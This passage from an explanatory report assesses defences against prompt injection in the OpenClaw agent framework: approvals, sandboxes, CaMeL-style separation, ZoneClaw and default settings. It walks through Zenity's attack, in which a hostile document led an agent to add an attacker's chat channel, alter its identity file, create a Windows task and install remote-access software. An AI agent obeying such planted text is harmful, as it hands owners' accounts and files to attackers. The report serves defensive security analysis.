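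An owner may also lack the information to decide whether to approve a command. OpenClaw's approvals apply to an exact command and, where possible, to the local file it names, but they do not trace everything a program might load once it starts. An owner can approve a familiar command without seeing all the code that will run. The project describes approvals as guardrails for the owner's intentions and recommends a sandbox where a strong boundary is needed.

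Approvals probably work best for rare and important decisions. ClawGuard moves much of the decision to the start of the task, when the owner knows what the task is and the agent has not yet read any hostile text. The researchers did not test whether people read the draft rules carefully, or still read them after several weeks.

### Sandboxes and separate machines

A sandbox limits what an injected command can reach even if every earlier defence has failed. When an owner switches on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's tools for running commands and reading and changing files operate inside it, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*. The standard version has no network connection, cannot change its own system files and runs without administrator rights. If the owner has set a command to run in a sandbox and none is available, the command fails instead of running directly on the computer.

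These limits make some ordinary work harder. The agent cannot download a program or edit a file in the owner's documents folder unless the owner grants access, and each grant gives an injected command the same access. The sandbox also doesn't affect what the model decides, so an agent allowed to send email can still send a hostile message.

The gateway stays outside the sandbox, on the owner's computer, along with the settings and account connections. An attack that works by changing the gateway's settings may therefore never involve the sandbox. Sandboxes also have flaws, as the Claw Chain advisories showed, and OpenClaw describes its own as "not a perfect security boundary".

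Using a separate machine gives the owner's computer stronger protection. OpenClaw can run an agent's coding work on a temporary cloud machine that holds no permanent passwords and receives credentials that expire after ten minutes. An attacker who took over that machine would find little to steal and would lose access when the job ended. Owners can get part of this benefit by running the whole agent on a spare computer, but if they connect the agent to their main email account, that account is as exposed as before.

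Companies usually combine several of these measures. OpenAI runs persistent agents with sandboxes, automated review of actions, separate identities for agents and monitoring.

### Keeping untrusted content from choosing actions

CaMeL goes further than a sandbox by preventing outside text from determining what the agent does. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich proposed it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line.

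Suppose an owner asks the agent to find the room number in the conference venue's latest email and send it to Maria.

1. The planning model sees the owner's request but not the email. It writes a short program: find the venue's latest email, extract the room number, look up Maria's address in the owner's contacts, and send her the number.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and passes it to the reading model, which has no tools. The reading model returns the room number. The planning model never sees the email's text.
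3. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and who may see it. The room number came from the venue and Maria's address came from the owner's contacts.
4. Before sending the message, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. The policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address came from the owner. Maria's did, so the message goes out. If the address had come from the venue's email, the interpreter would stop and ask the owner.

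If the venue's email contained hidden instructions to forward the owner's inbox to a stranger, the reading model might well try to follow them, but it could only return text. The program has no step for forwarding the inbox and the email cannot add one, so the inbox would not be forwarded even if the attacker completely controlled the reading model. The attacker could still return a false room number, which CaMeL would deliver to Maria.

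CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo test set, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. The loss is modest because most AgentDojo tasks have steps that a planner can foresee. Zhao and colleagues regard CaMeL as incompatible with open-ended agents, which decide on each tool call as they go. For example, an OpenClaw agent whose heartbeat checks the inbox and deals with whatever has arrived cannot plan its replies until it knows what the emails ask for.

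In 2026 Hanna Foerster and colleagues adapted the idea to agents that control a computer through its screen, in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*. Their planner writes a complete plan, including alternatives for different situations, before it sees anything on the screen. The loss of performance was much greater, with the best result keeping 57% of the performance that a leading model had without the protection. An attacker who controls a page cannot add a step to the plan, but can still try to make the agent take the wrong one of the planned alternatives.

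ZoneClaw applies a similar principle to an agent's memory, which it separates into trusted and untrusted zones. It lost much less usefulness in its designers' tests, but it relies on a language model to decide what moves between the zones.

OpenClaw's developers recommend a simpler arrangement, in which a restricted agent reads untrusted text and summarises it for the main agent. This removes the direct route from a hostile email to a command. It is weaker than CaMeL because the main agent chooses its actions after reading the summary, so an instruction that survives the summary can still influence it. The owner also has to limit how the reading agent can contact the main agent, since OpenClaw lets all of an owner's agents message one another by default.

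### The defences applied to Zenity's attack

Zenity's attack led from a document to a new chat channel and then to remote-access software. Nobody outside Zenity can replay it against each defence, so the table is based on how the defences work.

| Stage | What could stop it | What would only limit the damage |
|---|---|---|
| The model follows hidden text in the document | A label, a detector or a more resistant model, none of them reliably | A sandbox or a separate machine |
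| The agent adds the attacker's chat channel | CaMeL's separation, a rule against changing settings, or an owner who refuses the request | Running the agent on a separate machine with few accounts |
| The attacker copies and deletes files | Rules that block access to those files | A sandbox that contains only some of them |
| The agent changes its identity file and creates a Windows task | File protection for the identity file, a sandbox for the Windows task | A clean backup of the agent's files |
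| The agent installs remote-access software | A sandbox with no network, or a rule against downloading programs | A separate machine |

The second stage is the best place to stop the attack. Summarising a document does not require a new chat channel, so CaMeL's program would contain no step for adding one. ClawGuard's base rules forbid the agent to change its configuration, so they should stop it from adding a channel through any tool call that ClawGuard recognises. Owners could then no longer ask the agent to add a channel, but they rarely need a new one. OpenClaw's own list of permitted settings, introduced in April, would also have blocked the change if the agent had tried to make it through the guarded tool.

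Several defences become much weaker once the attacker has a channel to the agent, because the gateway treats the attacker's messages as the owner's. The gateway then has no outside text to label, and CaMeL would write its program from the attacker's request. The attacker might also be the person who reviews ClawGuard's draft rules. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not cover attackers who can change the user's instructions. Only limits that also apply to the owner, such as the base rules or a sandbox, would still work.

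A sandbox alone would therefore have limited the attack but not prevented the break-in. The attacker would probably still have gained the channel, because the gateway is outside the sandbox, and could have read whatever the agent could read. But creating the Windows task and installing the remote-access program would have required escaping the sandbox, so removing the channel and restoring the agent's files would probably have ended the attack.

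### What OpenClaw ships

OpenClaw lists its defences in order as identity, scope and then model, but on another page it calls the choice of model the owner's "first and cheapest layer". The two statements are consistent if they mean that owners should choose a strong model and still prepare for it to fail.

The default settings follow only part of this order. Identity checks are on, and the gateway accepts connections only from the owner's computer unless someone changes the setting. But these checks apply to the sender of a message, not the author of a document. Most limits on where the agent can act are optional.

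OpenClaw's documentation appears inconsistent about where commands run by default and whether they need approval. According to its trust-model page, commands run on the host computer without approval by default. A diagram in its draft threat model instead lists a "Docker sandbox (default)", with approvals for commands that run on the host. Docker runs software in isolated containers.

The trust-model page is right. In a comparison with Hermes Agent, updated on 27 August 2026, OpenClaw lists among its product's limits that the sandbox and command approvals are both off by default. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* confirms that commands run on the gateway's host without prompts. The diagram may be out of date, or it may mean that Docker is the standard choice once an owner turns the sandbox on.

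Version 2.0, released a few days later, did not change these defaults. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), an AI-generated summary of a critical review in The Register, mentions a new sandbox for untrusted code, which is off by default, and a new store that protects credentials from the agent but does not encrypt them on disk. In September a user who installed version 2026.9.3 saw "Default (Full Access)" in the interface, according to ClawBeat's *I Gave OpenClaw Access to My Mac* (2026).

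The same user later tested that version with a small Qwen model. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) reports that the agent could read, change and delete files outside its working folder, though it refused one request to create a file there. OpenClaw's built-in security audit flagged the setup as critical because a small model had web access without a sandbox. The audit is useful only if the owner runs it and acts on the result.

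Other parts of OpenClaw's security did improve. The security company Trail of Bits examined the project and confirmed 24 flaws, 2 of them high in severity and none critical (ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026)). Many involved permissions that got lost as a request passed through several steps, or code that checked one resource and then acted on another. The developers fixed every flaw that needed action, both in version 2.0 and in an older line that they still support. Users can therefore get the fixes without moving to 2.0, after which some users reported broken gateways and lost automations.

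### The dispute over defaults

OpenClaw's maintainers designed the defaults for one trusted person using their own computer. That person wants an assistant that can find a receipt, rename files or run a script without asking each time. They call running commands without approval "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience. Companies and cautious owners can run the same software in a sandbox, restrict its permissions and audit it regularly.

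ClawGuard's strictest setting reduced OpenClaw's usefulness by more than a tenth, and constant approval requests can lead people to switch protection off. A sandbox with no network and no access to the owner's files would also prevent many of the uses that attract people to OpenClaw, so some owners would disable the sandbox on the first day.

Critics reply that most people keep the default settings. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* contrasts OpenClaw with assistants that companies buy as a managed service, where the provider controls logins, logs and connections to other software. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) also notes that OpenClaw leaves more of the security configuration to its users.

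Version 2.0 strengthens this objection. It finds the AI subscriptions, keys and models already on a computer, and SiliconANGLE reports that it sets some options in advance so people can start talking to their agent sooner. Easier installation probably brings in more people who do not know what a sandbox is. Version 2.0 also adds shared sessions, which let several people work with the same agent, although OpenClaw still treats everyone who uses a gateway as trusted.

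The maintainers' case is weakest in assuming that a trusted user's requests can always be trusted. Trusting the owner is a good reason to run the owner's commands, but an agent that reads email and web pages also acts on requests influenced by strangers, as OpenClaw acknowledges on its prompt injection page. The critics are therefore right that the default is too permissive for an agent that reads outside text.

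OpenClaw could avoid a prompt for every command by leaving a trusted owner's agent largely unrestricted until it reads untrusted content, and restricting it after that. It already has part of what this would need, because it marks turns in which a tool has brought in text from the network. But text that arrives through other tools does not trigger the mark.

### NanoClaw and NemoClaw

Two related projects build in more isolation than OpenClaw, which by default puts no barrier between the agent's commands and the rest of the computer. One of them, NanoClaw, runs everything in containers by default, so owners get that barrier without changing any settings.

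OpenClaw's developers argue that putting a whole agent inside one isolated machine protects the host computer but doesn't separate the agent's parts from each other. If the model's commands run in the same place as the passwords for the owner's accounts, an injected command may still reach those passwords. OpenClaw can keep the passwords in the gateway and run the commands elsewhere, which is a better design if the owner has configured it. For owners who configure nothing, NanoClaw's container gives more protection. Li and colleagues did not include NanoClaw in their comparison of frameworks, so there are no comparable attack rates for it.

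NemoClaw is NVIDIA's version of OpenClaw. It runs the agent inside OpenShell, a sandbox enforced by the operating system's kernel, and applies a basic file and network policy by default. If the agent tries to contact an unapproved service, OpenShell intercepts the request and asks the operator whether to allow it, according to NVIDIA's *Which Open-Source Stack Adds Policy-Based Security Guardrails to an OpenClaw Assistant?* (2026). Operators should find this less tiring than approving every command, because an agent that does similar work each day will mostly contact the same services.

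In April 2026, the approved list included Telegram, which many owners need in order to talk to their agent. The network policy would not have blocked the Telegram channel in Zenity's attack, but it would have made downloading software from an unknown server harder. An owner who uses another messaging app could remove Telegram from the list.

NemoClaw's isolation also did little against planted instructions when Li and colleagues tested it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, probably because the agent needs to write to its own memory files wherever it runs, so those files are inside the sandbox with it.
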